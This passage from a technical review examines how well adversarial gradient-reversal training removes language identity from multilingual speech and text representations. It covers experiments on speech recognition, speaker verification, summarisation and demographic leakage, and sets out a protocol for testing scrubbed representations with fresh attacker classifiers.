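In speech, early measurements show partial removal. In *Adversarial Training for Multilingual Acoustic Modeling*, Hu, Sak and Liao (2019) trained a speech recogniser on seven languages, with between 13.5 hours (Dutch) and 363 hours (English) of audio for each. The languages shared the lower layers, and a reversed head on top of these layers predicted the language of each 25-millisecond frame of audio. A new linear classifier then identified the language of 48.8% of frames, compared with 62.2% for a multilingual recogniser trained without the head. If the seven languages were equally common, chance would be 14%. Hu and colleagues think the remaining language information survived because the recogniser has to distinguish sounds, and different languages use different sounds.

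With gradient reversal, the average word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per 100 words spoken, fell from 40.3 to 38.6. Six languages improved, French the most, by 4.1 points, but English got worse, from 33.0 to 36.9. However, the recogniser without the reversal head shared all four of its main layers between languages, while the one with the head shared only two and gave each language two layers of its own. Those extra layers could account for the improvement. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the recogniser without the head for each language, its average error rate fell to 38.5, almost the same as with reversal. Fine-tuning the adversarial recogniser in the same way raised its error rate to 39.7.

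The position of the head mattered a great deal. With one shared layer below it, the error rate rose to 43.6. With three shared layers, training was very slow and ended with nearly double the loss, probably because the encoder was too strong for the head and destroyed information about the sounds themselves.

Ding, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Self-Supervised Multilingual Speech Representation Learning Combined with Auxiliary Language Information*, used reversal earlier, while an encoder learned from untranscribed speech in 16 languages. After fine-tuning on transcribed speech, the average word error rate was 24.66, compared with 25.77 without the reversed head. Fourteen languages improved, but Armenian, Azerbaijani and Finnish accounted for about three quarters of the total gain. The result again depended on the settings, and with the head on the top layer and its weight ten times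 higher, the error rate was 25.98, slightly worse than with no head. Ding and colleagues did not test how much language information remained.

The most recent speech experiment had less encouraging results. In *MGhana-ST*, Acquaye, Johnson and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate speech in four Ghanaian languages into English text, using 12.8 hours of audio and the encoder of OpenAI's Whisper model. With a gradient-reversal language head, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 9.60 to 13.23 for Ewe but fell from 46.19 to 41.62 for Fante. The score for Twi fell slightly, the score for Ga didn't change, and the overall score fell from 23.72 to 23.38.

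These figures come from one run each, and Acquaye and colleagues warn that random variation between runs is large. Over three runs of the system without the head, Fante averaged 42.50, so most of its apparent loss comes from comparison with an unusually good run. Ewe averaged 8.49 over the same runs, with a standard deviation of 1.15, so its gain looks more reliable. Even so, a system trained on Ewe alone averaged 15.48. All the Ewe recordings also came from a different collection from the rest, so the head could have identified Ewe by recording conditions, and the encoder may have learned to hide those instead of the language. Acquaye and colleagues did not check whether the representation had changed.

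### Recognising speakers across languages

The clearest recent measurement comes from speaker verification, where a system decides whether two recordings have the same speaker. In *Dual-LoRA*, Shangguan, Du and colleagues (2026) froze a pre-trained speech encoder and added small trainable matrices to its layers. They then trained a new classifier to identify the language from the resulting speaker vectors. The last column gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often.

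| | Language identification | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 72.7% | 1.25% |
| Standard reversal | 55.0% | 0.96% |
| Anchored reversal | 49.0% | 0.91% |

In the anchored version, the language head trains on the speaker vectors, whose gradients are reversed, and on vectors from a separate group of added matrices that represent only language, whose gradients are not. Shangguan and colleagues wanted to keep the head focused on language, because voice features that only correlate with a language in the training data can help recognise the speaker. Standard reversal also lowered the error rate with two other encoders, from 1.25% to 1.07% and from 1.63% to 1.53%. The language scores show that a good deal of language information survived, but how much is hard to judge because the paper gives no chance level.

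*Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a reversed language classifier built for the same competition.

Menta's evidence for removal in the adapter for Indian languages is weaker. The reversed head's loss stayed near log 4 = 1.386, the loss from guessing uniformly among four languages, and Menta concluded that the vectors contained no usable language information. But λ was zero for the first 200 training steps, so nothing pushed the adapter to hide the language from the head, and the head still did no better than chance. This suggests that the head had not learned to detect the language, in which case its later failure is not evidence of removal.

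The adapter brought recordings of the same voice in different languages closer together. It reduced the gap in similarity between same-language and cross-language pairs from 0.082 to 0.013. The same-voice training objective also works towards this, so the improvement can't be attributed to reversal alone. On eight Indian-accented voices that were new to the adapter, the gap was larger with the adapter (0.026) than with the off-the-shelf encoder (0.006), though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

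### Summaries in another language

Solovyev and colleagues tested whether an adversary helps a model write summaries in a different language from the source text. They fine-tuned mBART, a multilingual model that reads and writes text, on English, Spanish and Russian articles, each paired with a summary in its own language. Without an adversary, the model almost never switched language when it should have, and none of the summaries it was meant to write in English for Russian texts were in English.

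The table shows ROUGE-L scores, which measure word overlap with a reference summary. The standard adversary uses the loss −log(1 − p) and the balanced one uses the uniform target, so neither is strictly gradient reversal.

| Source and summary language | No adversary | Standard adversary | Balanced adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish–English, Russian–English, Spanish–Russian (average) | 1.2 | 22.0 | 22.4 |
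| Turkish–English | 4.6 | 26.1 | 26.6 |
| English–Turkish | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Turkish–Turkish | 18.0 | 5.2 | 3.2 |

The gains in the top two rows are very large because the model started writing in the right language. But the standard adversary left the source language easy to recover, and the balanced adversary, which removed more of this information, added only about half a point. So a small change in how the encoder represented language was apparently enough to stop the model from copying the source language.

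Turkish was absent from the fine-tuning data, and the model's ability to summarise Turkish texts in Turkish collapsed. The model had probably relied on signs of Turkish in the encoder's output to select Turkish as the output language. When those signs became weaker, it had no fine-tuning examples in Turkish to compensate.

### When transfer improved

The amount of language information removed is a poor predictor of whether transfer improves. The standard adversary made summaries far better, even though the language was still easy to identify from the representations. In Tanti and colleagues' inference experiment, the score for identifying the language fell almost to zero, but task performance got worse. Speaker verification was the only task where language removal and performance improved together at every step.

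It seems to matter more which languages have task labels. The speech recognisers, the speaker systems and the summarisation model all trained on labelled data in several languages, and performance improved in most of them. With those labels, the task loss penalises the encoder for removing information that the task requires in any of those languages. Tanti and colleagues used labels only in English, so the task loss did not directly penalise such removal in the other 32 languages, and average performance fell. The Turkish summaries show the same contrast within a single model. This pattern comes from a handful of studies with different designs, and it has exceptions. In Ganin and Lempitsky's original experiment on digits, labels for one kind of image were enough for a large gain on the other.

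It is a discouraging pattern for the toxicity project, because the usual reason to remove language is that only English has labels.

Some reported gains may have other causes. *UniBERT* credits its language adversary with helping small encoders benefit from fine-tuning on many languages at once. Joint fine-tuning improved its three models by an average of 7.7% in relative terms over fine-tuning on each language separately, compared with 1.2% for four larger models trained without an adversary. But the models also differed in size and training, and the paper does not test a version without the adversary or measure how much language information remained. On natural language inference, XLM-RoBERTa-base gained 3.9 points from joint fine-tuning without an adversary, close to the 4.2 points gained by the largest UniBERT model. Also, if the flipped sign in the UniBERT loss applied to the language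 classifier's own parameters, the classifier would have learned to give wrong answers.

The earlier study of Romanian idioms and fixed expressions includes the comparison that *UniBERT* lacks. Avram and colleagues trained on labelled text in 14 languages, including Romanian. Adding a reversed head raised the F1 score on expressions absent from the training data from 58.2 to 59.1 with XLM-RoBERTa, and from 49.0 to 50.9 with multilingual BERT. Scores over all expressions fell by 0.75 and 0.25 points, respectively. A model pre-trained only on Romanian and fine-tuned only on the Romanian data scored higher than either on the new expressions, at 60.6.

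When labels exist in every language, giving the model separate parameters for each language has often worked better than removing language information. Ding and colleagues lowered the word error rate to 22.09 with small sets of language-specific weights, more than three times the improvement from reversal. These weights added only about half a million parameters to an encoder of 100 million. Ewe also did best with its own model. Speaker verification differs because a person's vector has to match across languages, and identifying the language doesn't help. The best evidence for reversal also comes from this task, where Shangguan and colleagues lowered the error rate with three different encoders by adding the adversary.

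## Why can information survive when the language head fails?

A language head that does no better than guessing is weak evidence that language identity has been removed. Its failure shows only that one classifier, at one point in training, could not predict the language from one vector. A new classifier may still predict it from the same representation. Elazar and Goldberg showed this in 2018 with labels other than language. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) cites their result as the reason adversarial training alone does not guarantee removal.

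### The experiment on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg tried to keep a tweet classifier from encoding the author's race, gender or age. The race labels came from a corpus whose creators had estimated race from each author's location and words. In practice, these labels separate African-American English from Standard American English, so race is the closest of the three attributes to language identity. The gender and age labels came from 436 Twitter users whose profiles annotators had checked by hand. The classifier's main task was to predict either whether a tweet's emoji had been happy or sad, or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. Elazar and Goldberg had deleted the emojis and mentions from the text.

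The encoder was an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text word by word, updating a single vector. The final vector, with 300 numbers, was the representation. The task head and the adversary each had one hidden layer of 300 units, and λ was 1. Each dataset had at least 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 test tweets, balanced so that guessing would be right 50% of the time on both the task and the hidden attribute.

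After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained an attacker, a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary. Both classifiers used the same training and test tweets. In the sentiment experiment, the adversary's accuracy on race after 50 epochs was 49.0%, but the attacker's was 56.0%. The other experiments gave similar results.

| Task and hidden attribute | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, with adversary |
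|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Reversal always removed something, though only 1.6 points for gender. The adversary's own accuracy was around 50% in all four experiments, so it did not show that one encoder leaked much more than another.

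Overfitting, in which the encoder hides the attribute only in the tweets it was trained on, does not fully explain why the information survives. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the original training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the information was still present in tweets that the adversary had trained on. Overfitting may still contribute, since the attacker did better on 166,000 new tweets from the race corpus, at 59.7%.

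### Did the attackers detect gender and age?

A year later, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, challenged part of this result in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They suspected the attackers had learned accidental patterns in one collection of tweets, so they repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the attackers on text from elsewhere. The table gives the attackers' accuracy, and chance is again 50%.

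| Test text | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, new authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Tweets from another dataset | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

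Outside the original collection, most of the attackers' scores were close to chance. The main exception was age on blogs, where the attacker was right 55.1% of the time. The attackers also failed to transfer when the encoder had trained without an adversary, which suggests that the encoder had never learned much about gender or age in general. When 28 people rated the tweets whose authors' gender the attackers had predicted most confidently, they could not tell men from women either.

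Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leakage came from correlations specific to one sample and would not bias the model's decisions on new text. Their evidence does not fully support this, because they trained the attackers on tweets and tested them on blogs or reviews. An attacker could fail on reviews because the encoder represents gender differently there, even if a new attacker trained on reviews would succeed.

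They did not retest race, for which the original leakage was largest. They also say their result is separate from the 2018 paper's main point, that adversarial training does not always remove an attribute. Later work supports that point with larger gaps. In *PASS*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six adversarial methods for hiding people's gender in motion-sensor data. On a scale where lower scores mean better protection, the adversaries from training scored between 0% and 18%, while new classifiers scored between 56% and 66%.

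Language is probably more like race in these experiments than like gender. Common words and spellings identify a language in almost any text, so an attacker that detects Spanish in tweets should also detect it in reviews. Accidental patterns can still occur when each language's data come from a different source, as with the Ewe recordings in the Ghanaian speech experiment.

### Stronger adversaries

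An obvious remedy is a stronger adversary. Elazar and Goldberg tried hidden layers of 500 to 8,000 units, other values of λ, and ensembles of adversaries with different random starting weights. They hoped that each adversary in an ensemble would detect a different sign of the attribute. They kept the attacker the same size throughout. The table shows the attacker's accuracy for race in the sentiment experiment and for gender and age in the mention experiments.

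| Adversary | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| Standard | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Larger hidden layer | 56.2–58.1% | 55.4–58.9% | 54.3–60.2% |
| Other values of λ | 56.8–60.2% | 54.9–57.8% | 53.2–58.5% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

No setting worked best for all three attributes. For race, every larger hidden layer and every other λ did slightly worse than the standard adversary. For age, 500 hidden units worked well, but with 5,000 the attacker did better than with no adversary. Many of these differences are too small to interpret, because with 10,000 test tweets, sampling variation alone can shift a score by about a point in either direction.

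Training broke down before the leakage disappeared. At a λ of 5, accuracy on sentiment stayed at 50%. With five adversaries, the main task made no progress for the first five epochs, and with ten it could not be trained. Elazar and Goldberg also tried deeper adversaries, dropout, restarting the adversary at intervals and giving it a head start of several epochs, but none improved on the methods in the table. *BLIND* (2022), a paper on removing bias from text classifiers, reports giving up on adversarial training early because it was too unstable.

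The results were more erratic when they skewed the training data so that race and sentiment were correlated, as language and toxicity are in the toxicity example. A single adversary lowered the attacker's accuracy from 73.5% to 60.6%, but the accuracy was 70.8% with two adversaries and 58.6% with five.

Ensembles of adversaries may help little because their members learn the same thing. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) found this on the same race corpus and added a penalty that pushed three adversaries to use different features. The model had a frozen encoder with two trainable layers on top. The penalty made training more stable and the sentiment predictions fairer, but race remained almost as easy to predict from the layer below the classifier's output. A linear attacker using that layer predicted race with 85.6% accuracy without an adversary,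 84.3% with one, 85.3% with three, and 84.5% with three and the penalty. Accuracy in predicting race from the sentiment classifier's output alone fell more, from 70.1% to 61.1%.

A stronger adversary can even make the attribute it is meant to remove easier to predict. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained adversaries on seven datasets of images, text and health records. When they raised the adversary's weight, race became easier to predict from photographs of faces, and authorship from Yelp reviews. They suggest that the adversary had dominated the rest of the training. In another experiment, on tweets, adversarial training cut accuracy on the main task from 76% to 58%, but an attacker's accuracy at identifying the author among 151 people fell only from 38% to 34%.

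### A head that lags behind the encoder

Making the adversary stronger may not address why information survives. In the tweet experiments, the attacker had the same architecture as the adversary, so the adversary could in principle have learned everything the attacker did. But the attacker trained on fixed vectors, while the adversary had to keep adjusting to an encoder that was being trained to make it fail.

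For example, suppose the first number in each vector is positive for English and negative for Spanish, and the language head has learned this. If the encoder moves the signal to the second number, the head's accuracy drops to chance, but a new classifier trained on the changed vectors would be right every time.

The head will eventually find the signal again, and the encoder can then move the signal somewhere else. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) observed a simple version of this. When they penalised the encoder for the probability the adversary gave to the correct one of two labels, the encoder learned to make the adversary predict the opposite label. A new classifier could then recover the attribute.

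The head's loss includes the head's own errors, so it gives only a lower limit on the language information in the representation. When the head fails, that limit is zero. Moyer and colleagues likewise note that the adversarial approach gives no upper limit on the remaining information. They suggest that training the adversary for longer between encoder updates might help by bringing it closer to the best possible adversary.

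The slow adversaries in Han and colleagues' study fit this explanation. With three layers, they should have been able to detect anything a linear attacker can, yet the linear attacker did very well. Their learning rate was a tenth of the main model's, so they may have learned too slowly to keep up with it. Han and colleagues themselves partly blame the frozen encoder.

A head can also be too accurate to train the encoder well. If it gives the right language a probability p, the gradient of its loss with respect to its score for that language has size 1 − p. With two languages, that is 0.5 when the head performs at chance but only 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the encoder gets a signal 50 times weaker when the language is easiest to detect. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes this as a problem early in training. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a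 paper on defending language models against misuse, suggests it as a possible reason why gradient reversal worked less well in its experiments than training the classifier and the model in alternating phases.

Both problems should be serious for language. Language is so easy to identify before any scrubbing that the head can quickly become too confident to provide much gradient. Later, having many languages makes it harder for the head to track changes in the representations. With 33 languages and 32 texts in a batch, the head trains on about one text per language at each step, so it may need many steps to adjust after the signal for Finnish moves.

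### A head that is too simple

An encoder can also store the language in a pattern that the head cannot represent, however long it trains. Suppose English texts have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and Spanish texts have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear head trained on cross-entropy gives each language a probability of one half for every text, but a classifier that multiplies the two numbers gets +1 for English and −1 for Spanish.

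This could happen in a real encoder if the first number separated questions from statements and the second did the same, but with its sign reversed in Spanish. The average vector would then be (0, 0) in both languages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) shows that, for a label with two values, a linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the two groups have different average vectors. Even when the averages are the same, a non-linear classifier may still tell the groups apart. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, argue that existing erasure methods remain vulnerable to non-linear attackers because they do not fully capture such patterns.

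Libovický and colleagues used only linear language heads and later classifiers in their multilingual BERT experiments, so their score for the [CLS] vector could understate the remaining language information. Kim and Lee found that a non-linear probe added little to a linear one, but they studied models that had not been trained to defeat a linear head.

A weak attacker can make removal look more complete than it is. Song and Shmatikov found much more leakage than Xie and colleagues had reported, and they attribute this to the earlier attacker, a logistic regression that was weaker than the adversary it was meant to check. Their own attackers had the same architecture as the adversary but still missed some information. On the face photographs, adversarial training lowered the attacker's accuracy on race from 62.2% to 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the most common group. They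 then trained a small network to convert the scrubbed vectors into approximations of an ordinary model's features. An attacker using the converted vectors reached 59.4%, so more than two thirds of the apparent removal was information that the standard attacker had failed to extract.

An overly simple adversary head does not explain the original tweet results, because the attacker in those experiments was no more complex than the adversary. If capacity had been the main problem, wider and deeper adversaries would have helped more consistently.

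### Information outside the head's input

The reversed gradient only penalises information in the vector that the head receives. If the head receives the [CLS] vector, the encoder can remove language identity from that vector and keep it in the word vectors. A toxicity probe that averages the word vectors could then use language identity as much as before.

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to summarise hospital records. They attached a reversed head to the vector of the input's last token to hide the patient's recorded race. There were five equally common categories, so chance accuracy was 20%. A linear attacker reached 20.3% on that vector, compared with 23.0% after the same training without reversal. On the mean-pooled vector, accuracy was about 32%, roughly the same as before training. The [CLS] and mean-pooled vectors of multilingual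 BERT showed a similar contrast.

The success on the last token is modest, since there were only three points to remove. It may also be temporary. When Liu and colleagues continued training from step 1,200 to step 2,000, a non-linear attacker's accuracy rose from 20.6% to 22.8%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

They also tried attaching a non-linear head directly to the mean-pooled vector, but even the best version left a linear attacker at 30.8%. They suggest that averaging combines weak cues from many tokens. For example, suppose each token vector contains a number that averages +0.1 in English and −0.1 in Spanish, with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that sees one token is right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. If the tokens vary independently, averaging 400 of them reduces the standard deviation to 1/20, and a classifier that sees the average is right 98%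 of the time. A language head that checks tokens one at a time could therefore be close to chance even when the average clearly reveals the document's language.

Information can also remain in an earlier layer. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the tweet experiments with BERT and placed a small scrubbing network between the encoder and the two heads. They trained this network mainly to make the adversary's output as uncertain as possible, which differs slightly from gradient reversal. The table shows F1 scores for new classifiers, where 50 is chance.

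| Representation | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained without an adversary | 81.7 | 68.6 | 59.0 |
| BERT's output, before the scrubbing network | 69.7 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Output of the scrubbing network | 58.2 | 48.6 | 50.5 |

Gender and age were close to chance in the final output, a better result than Elazar and Goldberg's. One stage earlier, all three attributes could still be predicted, and age was slightly easier to predict than without an adversary. The adversary's gradient reached BERT, but the scrubbing network could meet the adversarial objective without BERT having to remove everything. An adapter on a frozen multilingual model is the extreme case, because the model's weights can't change and only the adapter can remove information.

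### Rare words and rare languages

Some inputs appear too rarely for the reversed gradient to have much effect on them. In an encoder with a separate vector for each word, each batch of training texts updates only the vectors of the words it contains. The vector for the Spanish word "que" may get thousands of reversed updates in an epoch, while the vector for "murciélago" (bat) gets two or three and still encodes that the word is Spanish.

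Elazar and Goldberg looked for this effect after repeating the sentiment and race experiment ten times. They compared tweets on which at least nine of the ten attackers agreed with tweets on which the attackers were evenly split. Words found only in the first group were rarer in the training data than words found only in the second, and the difference was highly statistically significant. This fits the idea that rare words get too few updates, but it doesn't prove it. Unusual spellings such as "Bestfrand" are both rare and typical of one dialect, so they might reveal the author's race even after many updates.

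Rare words are also unlikely to be the main cause of the leakage. Elazar and Goldberg combined parts from two encoders, a leaky one trained without an adversary and a better-protected one trained with five. An attacker reached 54.8% accuracy on the protected encoder. Replacing that encoder's word vectors with the leaky encoder's raised accuracy to 59.3%, while replacing its LSTM instead raised accuracy to 67.8%. Most of the leakage therefore came from how the network combined words.

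Current multilingual models split rare words into shorter, more common pieces, which should reduce the problem for individual words, but whole languages can still be rare. The speech recogniser built by Hu and colleagues used 27 times as much English audio as Dutch. If training batches follow such proportions, Dutch contributes only a small part of the language head's loss, so training gives the encoder little incentive to remove information that identifies Dutch. If Dutch is equally rare in the test data, an attacker's average accuracy could fail to reveal that this information remains.

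## How should a scrubbed representation be tested for leakage?

The best way to test a scrubbed representation is to wait until its training has finished, then train new classifiers to predict language from it, giving them every advantage the language head lacked. If they succeed on unseen text, the representation still contains language information. Their failure is good evidence of removal only if they could have detected that information had it been there, so much of the work goes into showing that they could.

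### The protocol, step by step

1. Freeze the encoder, so that the attackers, unlike the language head, can learn from vectors that stay the same.

2. Discard the language head, including its weights. The encoder spent its training learning to defeat those weights, so they are a poor starting point for an attacker.

3. Train new attackers on text the encoder has not seen, from several random starts. An encoder may hide the language better in its own training texts than elsewhere. Single runs are also noisy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compared two layers of ELMo, an early language model, by how accurately a probe could tag parts of speech. The first layer won by 97.5% to 97.3% with one random start, and the second by 97.5% to 97.4% with another.

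4. Use linear, deep and kernel-based attackers. A kernel-based classifier, such as a support vector machine, judges a vector by its similarity to training examples, and it may succeed where a deep network trains badly. After one attempt at erasure, Akbari and colleagues found their deep networks at chance while a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. When they reduced the number of dimensions, the networks did as well as the support vector machine, so the information had been there all along.

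5. Test every layer and every pooled vector that later work will use. In the experiment on hospital records, race was close to chance in the last token's vector but not in the average of all the tokens.

6. Keep each document, author and source on one side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise an attacker can learn to recognise a Spanish-speaking author instead of Spanish. Barrett and colleagues removed shared authors for this reason. Splitting by source is harder, because every language then needs at least two sources, such as news and reviews.

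7. Test on parallel translations, so that topic can't stand in for language. If the English comments are about baseball and the Spanish ones about football, an attacker can get the language right by detecting the sport. Ramos Fernandez (2026), in *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, studied a different label but used suitable data, with the same 9,840 sentence pairs in English, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese. Even these data have a weakness. The Spanish and Dutch versions are corrected machine translations, so an attacker might detect translated text instead of the language.

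If language correlates with the task label, an attacker may also guess the language from task information. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) therefore trains separate attackers within each task class.

The more attackers are tried, the more likely one is to score well by luck. If ten attackers guess independently, the best of them will on average score 1.5 standard errors above chance. Choosing the best attacker on a validation set and scoring only that one on the test set avoids this problem. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, did this with 50 probes for each estimate.

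### How far from chance is far enough?

Someone who guesses among K equally common languages is right with probability 1/K. Over n independent test sentences, the standard error of the accuracy is

√((1/K) · (1 − 1/K) / n)

With ten languages and 1,000 test sentences, the standard error of accuracy under guessing is √(0.1 · 0.9 / 1,000) = 0.0095, or about one percentage point. Guessing scores between 8.1% and 11.9% about 95% of the time, so a score of 13% is evidence of leakage but 11% is not. If an attacker's true accuracy is 11%, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 5,700 test sentences for an 80% chance of detecting the leakage.

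Sentences from the same document are not independent. Suppose the 1,000 sentences come from 50 documents with 20 sentences each, and the correlation between an attacker's successes within a document is 0.2. The variance is 1 + 19 · 0.2 = 4.8 times as large, and the range for guessing widens to 5.9–14.1%, which includes the score of 13%, so that score is no longer convincing evidence of leakage.

### Checking the attackers and the data

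An attacker that identifies the language no better than chance may just be a bad attacker. One way to check is to run the same kind of attacker on the unscrubbed representation, where it should identify the language nearly every time. The attacker needs to be tuned separately for each representation, because scrubbing can change the scale of the vectors, and a learning rate that works on one representation may make training fail on the other.

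Passing this check is not quite enough, since scrubbing may leave a signal that is harder to learn than the original one. A stricter version adds an artificial language signal to the scrubbed vectors and makes it fainter until the attackers can no longer detect it. Akbari and colleagues also look at accuracy on the training data, and argue that if even a flexible classifier cannot fit that data, the groups probably overlap. But a classifier that failed to train properly would also fit the data poorly, so this evidence also depends on showing that the attacker can learn.

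Shuffling the language labels tests whether an attacker is succeeding for the wrong reason. If each document gets a random language label before training, accuracy on the test set should be at chance. Higher accuracy means something other than language is helping the attacker, most likely text from the same documents appearing in both the training and test sets.

A more specific shuffle can test for a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on a model's internal states at successive positions in its reasoning. Position alone could help predict the label, so the paper shuffled the labels among states at the same position and retrained the probes. The equivalent for language is to shuffle the language labels within each source and retrain the attacker. An attacker that does better with the real labels must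 be using more than the source. If each language comes from its own source, as Ewe did in the Ghanaian speech data, this shuffle leaves the labels unchanged, and the data cannot separate language from source.

An untrained encoder with random weights is another useful comparison, because it preserves much of the information in its input without having learned anything. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) found that a linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, compared with 96.6% from ELMo's second layer. High accuracy on a trained encoder therefore doesn't show that the information came from training. If attackers find the language more easily in a scrubbed representation than in an untrained one, the scrubbing has achieved very little.

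### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang worried that a flexible probe might succeed by learning the task itself, regardless of the representation. They designed control tasks that assign each distinct word a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. A probe can do well only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows results for part-of-speech tagging from ELMo's first layer.

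| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe's extra 0.1 points on the real task are poor evidence of anything about ELMo, given how well it memorises.

When testing for leakage, however, a probe's low selectivity is not a reason to dismiss its result. An attacker that has memorised "murciélago" as a Spanish word can still recover the language, and a toxicity probe could do the same. Pimentel and colleagues go further and reject selectivity as a way of choosing probes. They argue that memorising words is part of knowing a language, and that the most accurate probe always gives the best estimate of how much information is present.

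Selectivity can also mislead researchers studying a model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that looked like the least selective of those compared because it reached 74.5% on a control task, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. In a leakage test, a control task is best used only after an attacker has succeeded, to find out how the attacker works.

### Description length

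Two attackers can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov measure that effort with description length. If a sender knows the language of every sentence and a receiver has only the vectors, the description length is the number of bits the sender needs to tell the receiver every sentence's language.

In the version that is easiest to implement, the sender transmits a small first batch of labels at full price, which is log<sub>2</sub> K bits each. Both sides then train identical probes on the labels sent so far. The next label costs −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gave it. After each batch they retrain on everything sent, until no labels are left. With t<sub>1</sub> labels in the first batch, the total is

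t<sub>1</sub> · log<sub>2</sub> K − Σ log<sub>2</sub> p(label | vector)

where the sum covers all later labels. For 10,000 sentences in ten equally common languages, the cost without any help from the vectors is 33,219 bits. If a probe can learn the languages from a few dozen examples, the total falls to a small fraction of this. If it needs thousands of examples, the saving is much smaller, even when the final accuracy is the same.

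On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe scored 96.3% on a control task with random labels and 93.7% on real tagging. But the description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, was 302 kilobits for the random labels and only 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe settings, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order eight times, while description length ranked them correctly every time.

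*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports description length alongside accuracy for erased representations. If scrubbing raises the description length but leaves the attacker's final accuracy unchanged, it has made language identity harder to learn from the representation without removing it.

### From a loss to an amount of information

An attacker's loss can be converted into a minimum amount of information. As with the language head, its expected cross-entropy on new text, CE, is never below H(L|h), and therefore

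I(h; L) = H(L) − H(L|h) ≥ H(L) − CE

With ten balanced languages, H(L) is ln 10 = 2.30 nats. If the attacker's loss is 2.00 nats, the representation holds at least 0.30 nats of information about the language. A representation that made the language certain for 13% of sentences and gave no information about the language of the rest would also hold 0.30 nats.

The measured loss also has a sampling error. If the losses on individual sentences have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error over 1,000 independent sentences is 0.025. With 95% confidence, the safe claim is then "at least 0.26 nats".

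The bound is valid only if the attacker's loss is measured on held-out text. An attacker that has memorised its training sentences has a loss near zero on them, which would seem to prove 2.30 nats of leakage even if it did no better than chance on new sentences. Testing on the data used to fit the erasure method can also hide leakage. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a linear erasure method was fitted to face images, and a linear probe trained and tested on those same images was exactly at chance in every case. On new images, a linear attacker did slightly better than chance, and a non-linear one still recovered the attribute.

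Subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't show how much information scrubbing removed. If the bound is 2.2 nats before scrubbing and 0.3 after, the amount removed isn't necessarily 1.9, because the true amount left may be much more than 0.3. Pimentel and colleagues encountered this problem with multilingual BERT. In theory, a word's vector in context holds at least as much information about its part of speech as the word alone, but in six of eleven languages their estimate for BERT was slightly lower than for simple vectors that ignore context.

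### Why a failed attack gives no upper limit

If the best attacker's loss is 2.30 nats, the lower bound on the mutual information between the vectors and the language is zero, and the true value could be anything from 0 to 2.30. Pimentel and colleagues give a reason to expect a high value. An encoder almost never gives two different sentences exactly the same vectors, so a large enough lookup table could recover the sentence from its vectors. In this sense, BERT's vectors hold as much information as the original text. The same argument applies to a scrubbed encoder, unless it gives English and Spanish sentences identical vectors. The mutual information that gradient reversal is supposed to minimise may therefore hardly change, even when the language has become very hard to detect.

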